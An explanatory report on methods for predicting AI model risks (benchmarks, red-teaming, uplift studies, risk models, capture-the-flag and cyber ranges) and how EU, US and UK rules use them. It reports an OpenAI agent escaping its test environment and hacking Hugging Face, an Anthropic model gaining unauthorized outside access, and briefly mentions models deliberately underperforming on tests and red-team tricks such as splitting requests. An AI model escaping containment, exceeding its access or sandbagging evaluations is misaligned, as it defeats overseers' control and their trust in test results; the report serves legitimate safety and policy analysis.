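# Tools for Predicting and Explaining the Risks of Particular AI Models, and Their Use in Regulation

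## What is a risk-assessment tool for an AI model, and why would a regulator want one?

A risk-assessment tool for an AI model is any repeatable procedure that estimates or explains the harm a particular model could cause. The term covers a set of hacking exercises with a scoring rule, a questionnaire for officials, a statistical forecast, an inspection of the numbers inside the model, and a chain of estimated probabilities that runs from a model's abilities to losses in the world. People use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

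Most of the models at issue are general-purpose models that can write text, produce software and operate a computer. These abilities form during training on very large amounts of data, without a programmer writing them in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that even developers often have trouble predicting which abilities a model will acquire. A company can therefore finish a model without knowing what harm it could do, and a regulator usually knows less than the company.

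*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical means, argues that the EU AI Act, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and China's rules for particular sectors all assume that a system's risk can be assessed before the system goes into use. It objects that "the measuring instrument is missing." That is slightly too strong, since companies and outside groups do run tests before release, but a regulator who must judge risk without an agreed way to measure it is badly placed. Waiting for better evidence may mean that a rule arrives after the damage, while a rule made early may turn out to be useless or harmful. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

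### One release decision

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to sell access to it next month. A regulator must decide whether the model could help criminals break into company networks. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

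The harm here is damage such as stolen customer records or a hospital locked out of its own files. A hazard is a source of possible harm, here the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The hazard can be large and the risk small, for instance while the model is on an isolated machine in the company's laboratory. A single figure for risk can also hide a choice about how to weigh likelihood against severity. A hypothetical 2% yearly chance of a break-in that costs $500 million and a 50% yearly chance of one that costs $20 million both come to an average loss of $10 million a year, but few regulators would treat them alike.

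Next, the regulator has to ask about both the model's capability and its tendency. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes the capability that matters here as the ability to discover vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them, make good decisions once inside a network, and evade the people and software that watch for intruders. Tendency, which papers often call propensity, is what the model is inclined to do in a given situation, such as whether it refuses when a criminal asks for help, or whether it would slip a subtle flaw into an honest customer's code while working for them.

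Criminals already intend harm, so in this case the risk depends mostly on the model's capabilities, and its tendency to refuse mainly determines how hard they have to work. Shevlane and colleagues propose a cautious rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misapplies them unprompted. The company then has to show that its controls and the model's tendencies will prevent that harm. By "extreme" they mean something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single ordinary ransom attack falls far below that threshold, so a regulator concerned about such attacks needs a lower one.

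The regulator might test a model's capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain 200 programs with known flaws and award a point for each flaw the model exploits. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, the regulator can compare the score with that of last year's model. But a benchmark can't adapt to the model's answers the way a criminal can. In red-teaming, which partly fills this gap, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, for example by posing as a security student or by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking steps. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, but a failed one is weaker evidence that they work, because a more patient attacker might still succeed.

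None of this shows what the criminals would gain from the model. To find out, the regulator needs to measure uplift, which is how much access to the model raises a person's or group's chance of doing something. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with the model and with a baseline, such as the ordinary internet. If 5 in 100 novices break into a practice network with the internet alone and 15 in 100 do so with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If the model had made no difference, a high benchmark score would have meant little for novices, though it might still matter for experts.

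*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could manage without the model. This is a sensible test, but its result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes every model already on sale, each new release can look harmless compared with the one before it, while the total help available to criminals keeps growing.

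### The model and the system around it

The company's product in the example has at least two layers, the model and the system. The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The system is one or more models together with everything that makes them usable, such as a chat window, filters that block some content, and tools for searching the web or running code. Customers, including criminals, normally use the system.

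The layers can differ a good deal in what they can do. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. A language model combined with a search engine and a calculator does better, though the model itself has not changed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, argues that a model with internet access needs different and probably stricter tests because it can do more, including more harm.

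Filters, by contrast, restrict what users can get from a model, which is why Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without such additions. Testing the full system shows the regulator what an ordinary customer could extract, while testing the bare model shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what anyone could do if the company published the model for download. Users can strip safeguards from a published model fairly easily, and the company cannot recall it. Models can also leak after a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered the internal numbers, or weights, of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several public websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

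The system also keeps changing after the regulator approves it. Users discover that a model solves more problems when they tell it to reason step by step, customers train it further on their own data, and the company adds a tool. These changes make an assessment outdated, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of it regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update.

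### Predicting and explaining

A regulator may want this testing to predict how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The regulator may also want an explanation of what in the model, or in the way people use it, produces the harm.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of how prediction and explanation fit together. A model is rated (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities, and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0) of them. The model has enough of every ability except the second, where the task demands 4 and the model has 2. One can therefore predict that the model will fail and explain the failure by that shortfall. One can also ask what would happen if the second ability rose or the task became easier.

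In the hacking case, the regulator hopes the model will fail, which makes the explanation more valuable. Suppose the second ability is planning over many steps. A regulator who has only the prediction that the model will not complete a break-in might approve it. The explanation adds that planning is the only thing missing. A criminal who plans well, or who has a second program to do the planning, could supply it, and the prediction would no longer apply. Shevlane and colleagues note more generally that users, hired helpers or other AI systems can sometimes provide a capability that a model lacks.

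The explanation in the toy case stops at the model's abilities. A deeper one would describe the computations inside the model. Anderljung and colleagues imagine finding that a model internally represents what its user believes, and that this representation affects what the model tells the user is true. That would be a sign that the model can manipulate people, and someone who saw only a list of its answers might never notice it.

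A prediction can be enough for a yes-or-no decision on release, but the cases in between are harder. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a scheme that ties deployment rules to assessed risk. If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the scheme adds no restrictions. If testers find no severe risks but remain notably unsure, the company monitors use closely and limits who may receive the weights. If severe risks cannot be reduced with enough confidence, the company does not release the model and considers deleting it. For models with some severe risks and some safe uses, the options include identity checks on customers, limits on further training, and bans on certain applications.

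The hacking model plausibly belongs in that last group, and a probability doesn't help the regulator choose among the options. The choice depends on where the criminals' advantage comes from. If it comes mostly from a tool that lets the model scan networks, the company can withhold the tool from customers whose identity it has not checked. If the model refuses a whole request but answers it in pieces, identity checks may do little to stop someone willing to lie and split up the request, and a filter that checks entire conversations looks more promising.

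Explanation also offers some protection against superficial fixes, where a developer trains the model until a bad score improves but leaves the cause in place. Shevlane and colleagues warn of this, comparing it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and want developers to find out why a dangerous capability or tendency arose before they adjust the training. But explanation isn't enough on its own either. A regulator who knows exactly how a break-in would happen may still not know whether to expect one a year or a thousand.

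### How the proposal developed, 2018 to 2023

The idea of formally assessing an AI system before use came from environmental law. US federal agencies must evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and report the findings in an impact statement. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed a similar assessment for software that public agencies use in policing, criminal justice or schools. Before acquiring such a system, an agency would disclose its purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and plan how outside researchers could examine it later. The public could comment and challenge an inadequate assessment.

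Canada has required its federal government to carry out an assessment of this kind since April 2019 (Kaye 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*). Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the responsible official must complete and publish the assessment before a system goes into production. The current version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the 169 risk points, places the project in one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. For example, a project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is level III ("high impact"), but the deduction would lower its score to 48%,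 which is level II.

Anyone can recalculate the score, and departments can compare their results. But the score comes from officials' answers rather than from running the software, and questions about the algorithm account for only 15 of the 169 points. An official who doesn't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the project look safer. The approach also assumes a known use, such as deciding on a benefit claim, but the hacking model has no single use.

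In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, three IBM researchers, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), proposed assessing the model itself rather than its documentation. They considered an organization that receives a finished model from a vendor, with no record of how it was built. The assessment would resemble a home inspection or a mechanic's check of a used car, in which the inspector examines the thing "as is," with instruments, and writes a report. The assessor would need at least enough access to send the model inputs and see its outputs. The assessment would cover accuracy, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack, and how well people can understand the model's decisions.

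Piorkowski and colleagues also set out what a good measurement needs. It should give the same value whoever takes it and capture the quality the assessor has in mind. A difference between two models' scores should reflect a meaningful difference in risk. The measure should work across types of model and improve when the model does. US law could already limit how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator uses in a year, while AI rules mostly prescribed processes and documents.

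They acknowledged several obstacles. Fairness alone had more than 70 competing measures. A summary score can hide the one result that matters. Assessments tailored to different uses are also hard to compare, because a model that spots factory defects, for example, doesn't need a fairness score. The hacking example shows a further gap. The five dimensions mostly concern whether a model does its intended job properly and withstands attack, so they don't cover a model that works well for a criminal.

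The 2023 proposals addressed that gap. Shevlane and colleagues, among them staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that rules based on the area of use would miss models whose capabilities make them dangerous even in seemingly low-risk settings. They listed nine capabilities to test for, from cyber-offense and weapons acquisition to a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and wanted the results to inform decisions on training, release and security. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested whether they could spread copies of themselves. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that relying too heavily on such tests could lead companies to release risky models.

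Anderljung and colleagues proposed using mandatory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection to give officials what they called regulatory visibility, or knowledge of what companies were developing. They also wanted risk assessments before release, scrutinized by outside experts, and discussed licenses for the riskiest models. They worried that hasty rules could make immature practices hard to change, burden small firms and entrench large ones. Their scheme for release decisions depended on a robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which they conceded did not yet exist.

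## What do current laws and proposals ask for?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on advanced AI models without waiting for the comprehensive tests that the 2023 proposals relied on. Most of these laws require a company to assess its own model and report the result, but let it choose the method. Some newer proposals would have a government set the scale or run the tests itself.

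### The EU Code of Practice, step by step

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

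The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a Code of Practice, gives the details. Independent experts led the drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

Suppose a signatory is the company from the earlier example, whose model is good at breaking into networks. It must first identify the systemic risks that come from the model (Commitment 2). Four risks are on the list for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights.

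For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, such as a gang using the model to lock the files of forty hospitals in the same week. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate." An ordinary ransom attack on one firm would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, so this process is of little use to a regulator concerned about such attacks.

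The company then analyses each risk (Commitment 3). It starts with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts, expert interviews, and what rival products can do.

Measure 3.2 then requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of the model itself, covering its capabilities, its tendencies, its effects, and what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might notice behavior nobody thought to look for. The Code lists benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations as examples, but doesn't require any one of them.

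An appendix sets stricter standards for the quality of these tests. Results must be accurate within the test setting, a reasonable guide to what the model does outside it, and reproducible by other people. The company must also do serious capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Its effort must at least match what the relevant criminals could make. For the hacking model, testers would need to provide network-scanning tools and plenty of attempts, and use a version with as few safeguards as possible. Typing questions into a chat window and recording the refusals would not be enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

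The appendix suggests that testers need at least 20 business days, or about a month, for most risks and methods.

Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling. A risk model is an explicit account of the steps from a hazard to a harm, often with a probability or quantity for each step. In the hospital scenario, the gang has to get access to the AI model, get around its refusals, find a flaw in the hospitals' software, move through the networks unnoticed, and lock the files before anyone reacts. The harm also depends on the hospitals lacking backups good enough to recover quickly.

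The measure requires the company to use methods that are at least state of the art, build on its scenarios, and take into account the information it has gathered. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the pathways to harm, so a careful list of the steps leading to harm, without numerical estimates, could plausibly satisfy the measure.

Any numbers come in Measure 3.4, which requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros, a cell in a grid such as "unlikely" and "high impact," or a single word such as "moderate."

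This gives companies a lot of freedom in how they report risk. If one company reports a 1–3% yearly chance of €300–600 million in damage and its rival reports "moderate," a regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous, or even whether "moderate" means a rare disaster or frequent smaller losses. A number is specific enough for other people to dispute and later check, though it may be no better founded than a word.

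### Deciding and reporting

After estimating a risk, the company decides whether it is acceptable (Commitment 4). The company writes the criteria itself, in a document called a Safety and Security Framework, and must justify them. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model.

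The company has to leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after testing, safeguards that users get around, and errors in the assessment. When it sets the margin, it should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is sensible, but it requires someone to have recorded how accurate those assessments were.

A company's estimate of a risk is only loosely connected to its decision to accept that risk. Measure 3.4 requires the company to estimate probability and severity, but the tiers can be defined by capabilities alone. The company must take its estimate into account, but it need not state what probability of harm it would refuse to accept. It could therefore approve the hacking model because its benchmark score falls in an acceptable tier, and give little weight to the estimate of damage.

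The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (Commitment 7). The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also include all the relevant test results, a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reading these samples can often show whether a model scored zero on a hacking test because it lacked the skill, because it refused to try, or because the testing software crashed.

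The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. The Code therefore leaves the release decision to the company instead of requiring a license, and the AI Office may not see the company's reasons until launch day.

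After that, the company has to update the report when something important changes, such as the model's tools or how it is used, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested light reassessments about twice as often, though the Code also requires continuous monitoring. The company has five days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

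### What "state of the art" means

These requirements depend heavily on the phrase "state of the art", which the European Commission's glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice." Best practice means what model providers accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company therefore can't defend its method just by showing that its competitors use it too.

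An advantage of this definition is that the requirement rises as research improves, without amendments to the Code. But it doesn't specify any methods or a body to decide which work is at the forefront. If two research groups disagree about how to model the risk of a cyberattack, a company can choose either approach, record its reasons and show them to the AI Office on request.

A method can be "state of the art" without being accurate, because the term only compares it with other methods. If every available way of estimating the harm from a hacking model is off by a factor of a hundred, the best of them is still state of the art. The Code requires results to be "suitably calibrated" as a guide to behavior outside the test, but it doesn't specify how close the match has to be, and it sets no maximum error for an estimate of risk.

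The Code can be specific about more established fields. For protecting a model against theft, it describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It has no comparable description for attackers like the gang in the hospital scenario, probably because people have much more experience with computer security than with forecasting the harm from an AI model.

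The experts who led the drafting seem to have expected the AI Office to fill some of these gaps. In a statement accompanying the final text, they recommended reviews about every two years, continuing guidance on how to comply, and 100 staff for the office's safety unit. They also warned that no one there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. By November 2026 the office was doing at least some of this work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

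The same experts had drafted the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. Otherwise a small office would have to read hundreds of reports, many about models that add little risk.

### What the AI Office can do with a bad assessment

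The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a company to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

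Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must be based on a serious and substantiated concern from an Article 92 evaluation. Although companies do most of the assessing, the AI Office therefore needs a credible way to test models, or it would struggle to order safeguards that a company thinks are unnecessary. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

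The AI Office's first formal requests for information covered safety, security and copyright. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August 2026 and reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

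These first requests followed two incidents earlier in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews.

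Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Code doesn't require the full assessment until a model is about to go on the market, and an agent may escape from a test before then. Lighter tests during development are supposed to cover that earlier period, but they don't have to meet the appendix's strict standards.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But its known enforcement steps through November were requests for information.

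### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main assessment duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment and the results. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risk from models used inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

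The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

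The law sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood, so a company has to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident is "material" or whether the chance must be as high as one in ten.

The definition is surprisingly narrow when applied to the hacking model. If a gang closely directs the model throughout a $2 billion attack, the attack appears to fall outside the wording on cyberattacks because there is meaningful human supervision. If the gang tells the model to find victims and then leaves it alone for a week, the attack may count. A hundred separate attacks that cost $20 million each would also do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold for a single incident.

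SB 53 treats information available elsewhere more carefully than many proposals do. It excludes such information only if people could get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous advice from its new model by showing that an earlier model gave the same advice. This rule deals with the shifting baseline described earlier, at least for information.

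New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's ordinary rule (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

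These laws rely heavily on documents that the companies write. In California, a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments. Breaking a promise to stop deployment when a model passes a named test would be easy to see, so making that promise carries much more legal risk than promising to consider appropriate measures. How much the laws achieve therefore depends a good deal on what the frameworks contain.

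### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A typical framework describes which dangers the company looks for, when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection, what the protection would be, and who decides.

Ideally these parts form a set of if-then rules. The "if" uses a key risk indicator, a measurable result, such as a benchmark score, that is evidence about the level of risk. The "then" specifies how well the safeguards must work. Under a hypothetical rule for the hacking model, if it can break into a practice network in more than 20% of attempts, the company would have to block at least 99% of attack requests in red-teaming before selling access. To justify those figures, the company would need a risk model that shows why 99% is enough and 90% is not.

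Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how close the twelve frameworks came to this ideal, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each framework a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations from the framework, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore in commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

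The risk identification part of the score covers risk modelling, the classification of known risks, and the search for unknown ones. The median score for all three together was 16%, and the imaginary best company would score 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

The results are more discouraging for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. The median score was 17%, and combining the best commitments from all the companies raised it to only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The combined score for governance, meaning who decides and who checks, was 75%. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods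 for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, stricter laws alone won't fix the problem, because companies don't yet have reliable methods to commit to.

That can't be the whole explanation, since many of the weaknesses have nothing to do with science. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so the standard could fall for everyone at once. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, which poses little technical challenge.

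The scores should be interpreted with caution. They measure written commitments, so a vague or polished document can give the wrong impression of how carefully a company tests its models. Scoring also involves judgment, and the standard used comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. That standard sets a high bar for a young industry, and the comparisons between criteria are probably more informative than the low totals. The scores also apply to particular versions of documents that companies revise, and the researchers found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

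### Proposals for governments to set the scale or run the tests

If companies choose the method, the threshold and often the wording of their own promises, one remedy is for a government to take over some of these choices. In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a strong version of this remedy, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would run standardized and classified tests and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or an adversary using a model as a weapon. Developers would have to take part and provide materials such as code and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

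The bill comes closer than the state laws to calling for a public tool that estimates risk. But the department would have to invent that tool, and a large budget and access to secrets don't by themselves provide a way to turn a test result into the likelihood of an incident.

The White House has chosen a much lighter approach, with tests that companies can decline. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test the hacking abilities of advanced models before wide release, and officials completed it by August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests measure only a hazard, so someone would still have to estimate how much damage is likely to follow.

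Other American proposals focus on a common hazard scale or a permanent regulator. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the standards agency NIST, national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. This system would follow the example of hazard categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

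With a shared scale, "moderate" would mean the same thing at every company. But six months seems very optimistic, because a biosafety level refers to organisms whose effects people have studied for decades, while an AI model can gain new abilities when somebody connects it to a new tool. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

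Britain has a public body with experience of testing these models, the AI Security Institute, but no law obliges companies to cooperate with it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The institute can't insist on seeing a model before release, compel a company to disclose an incident, or make a company act when the institute judges the risks to be more serious than the company does. The committee also found that Britain has no power to halt deployment and doesn't require safety evidence before release.

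The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. The committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide what risks society accepts. Under the EU Code, by contrast, each company proposes its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office. The committee's position is easier to defend in principle, since the people who would suffer from an attack on hospitals never agreed to the company's criteria. But it is harder to carry out, because a minister would have to say publicly what chance of such an attack is tolerable.

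The British government hasn't gone that far. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee in September that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. He presented them as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Independent verification could involve experts embedded in the companies. None of the four principles includes a risk threshold or a method for estimating risk.

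The table compares who does the assessing under each instrument and how much freedom they have over the method.

| Instrument | Who assesses | What they must estimate or decide | Is a method prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, usually with outside evaluators | Probability and severity of each systemic risk | No, but tests must meet quality rules and be "state of the art" |
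| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Compliance, or systemic risk in the EU | No |
| California SB 53 | The company | Whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | No, the company describes its own |
| New York RAISE Act (2027) | The company | Risks covered by its published framework | No, the company describes its own |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027) | The company, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Risks covered by its published framework | No, the company describes its own |
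| Company safety frameworks | The company | Mostly whether a model has reached a capability threshold | The company chooses |
| US voluntary hacking tests | Government, with companies that agree | Hacking ability | Yes, a government framework |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Department of Energy | Likelihood of loss of control, hostile use and other incidents | The department would develop the tests |
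| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (proposal) | Independent examiners | Whether safeguards match the model's hazard level | Agencies would write a common scale |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (proposal) | Companies, with independent verification | Whether a model stays within risk limits set by government | Not yet |

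## How are a model's dangerous capabilities measured, and what do the scores show?

The laws in the European Union, California and New York all depend on somebody finding out what a model can do. Testers can test the model on a benchmark, have it work through a realistic simulation, or run an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't.

### Benchmarks

The simplest benchmark works like a written exam. Testers ask the model a few hundred questions, and a program compares its answers with an answer key. An exam on hacking mostly shows whether the model knows the subject, so testers also give it practical tasks.

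The usual test of a model's hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester sets up a small computer system with a flaw in it and hides a string of characters, the "flag," where only someone who exploits the flaw should be able to read it. The model gets a command line, a goal and a limit on how much work it can do, often counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If it submits the right string before reaching the limit, it scores a point. Because a model doesn't act the same way every time, the tester runs each task several times and reports the average.

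Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' cyber capabilities with a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tier. No model could complete any expert-tier task before April 2025.

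Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports more recent results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One of its benchmarks, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. Between the older GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top group, "Elite."

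Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either this was partly luck, or difficulty for models doesn't quite match difficulty for people. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model that does poorly on medium tasks will do worse on hard ones.

A benchmark can show that one model is better than another at these tasks under these conditions, and a genuine success proves that the model has at least that much skill. But the AI Security Institute points out that even expert tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that the usual challenges are unrealistic, fairly simple, and poor at representing the monitoring a real defender would have in place. The institute therefore began building whole networks to test models on.

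### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines and services on which the model has to carry out an entire attack. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Counting steps lets evaluators compare models even when none of them finishes. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

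The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate way in. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the institute took five months to design, build and secure it.

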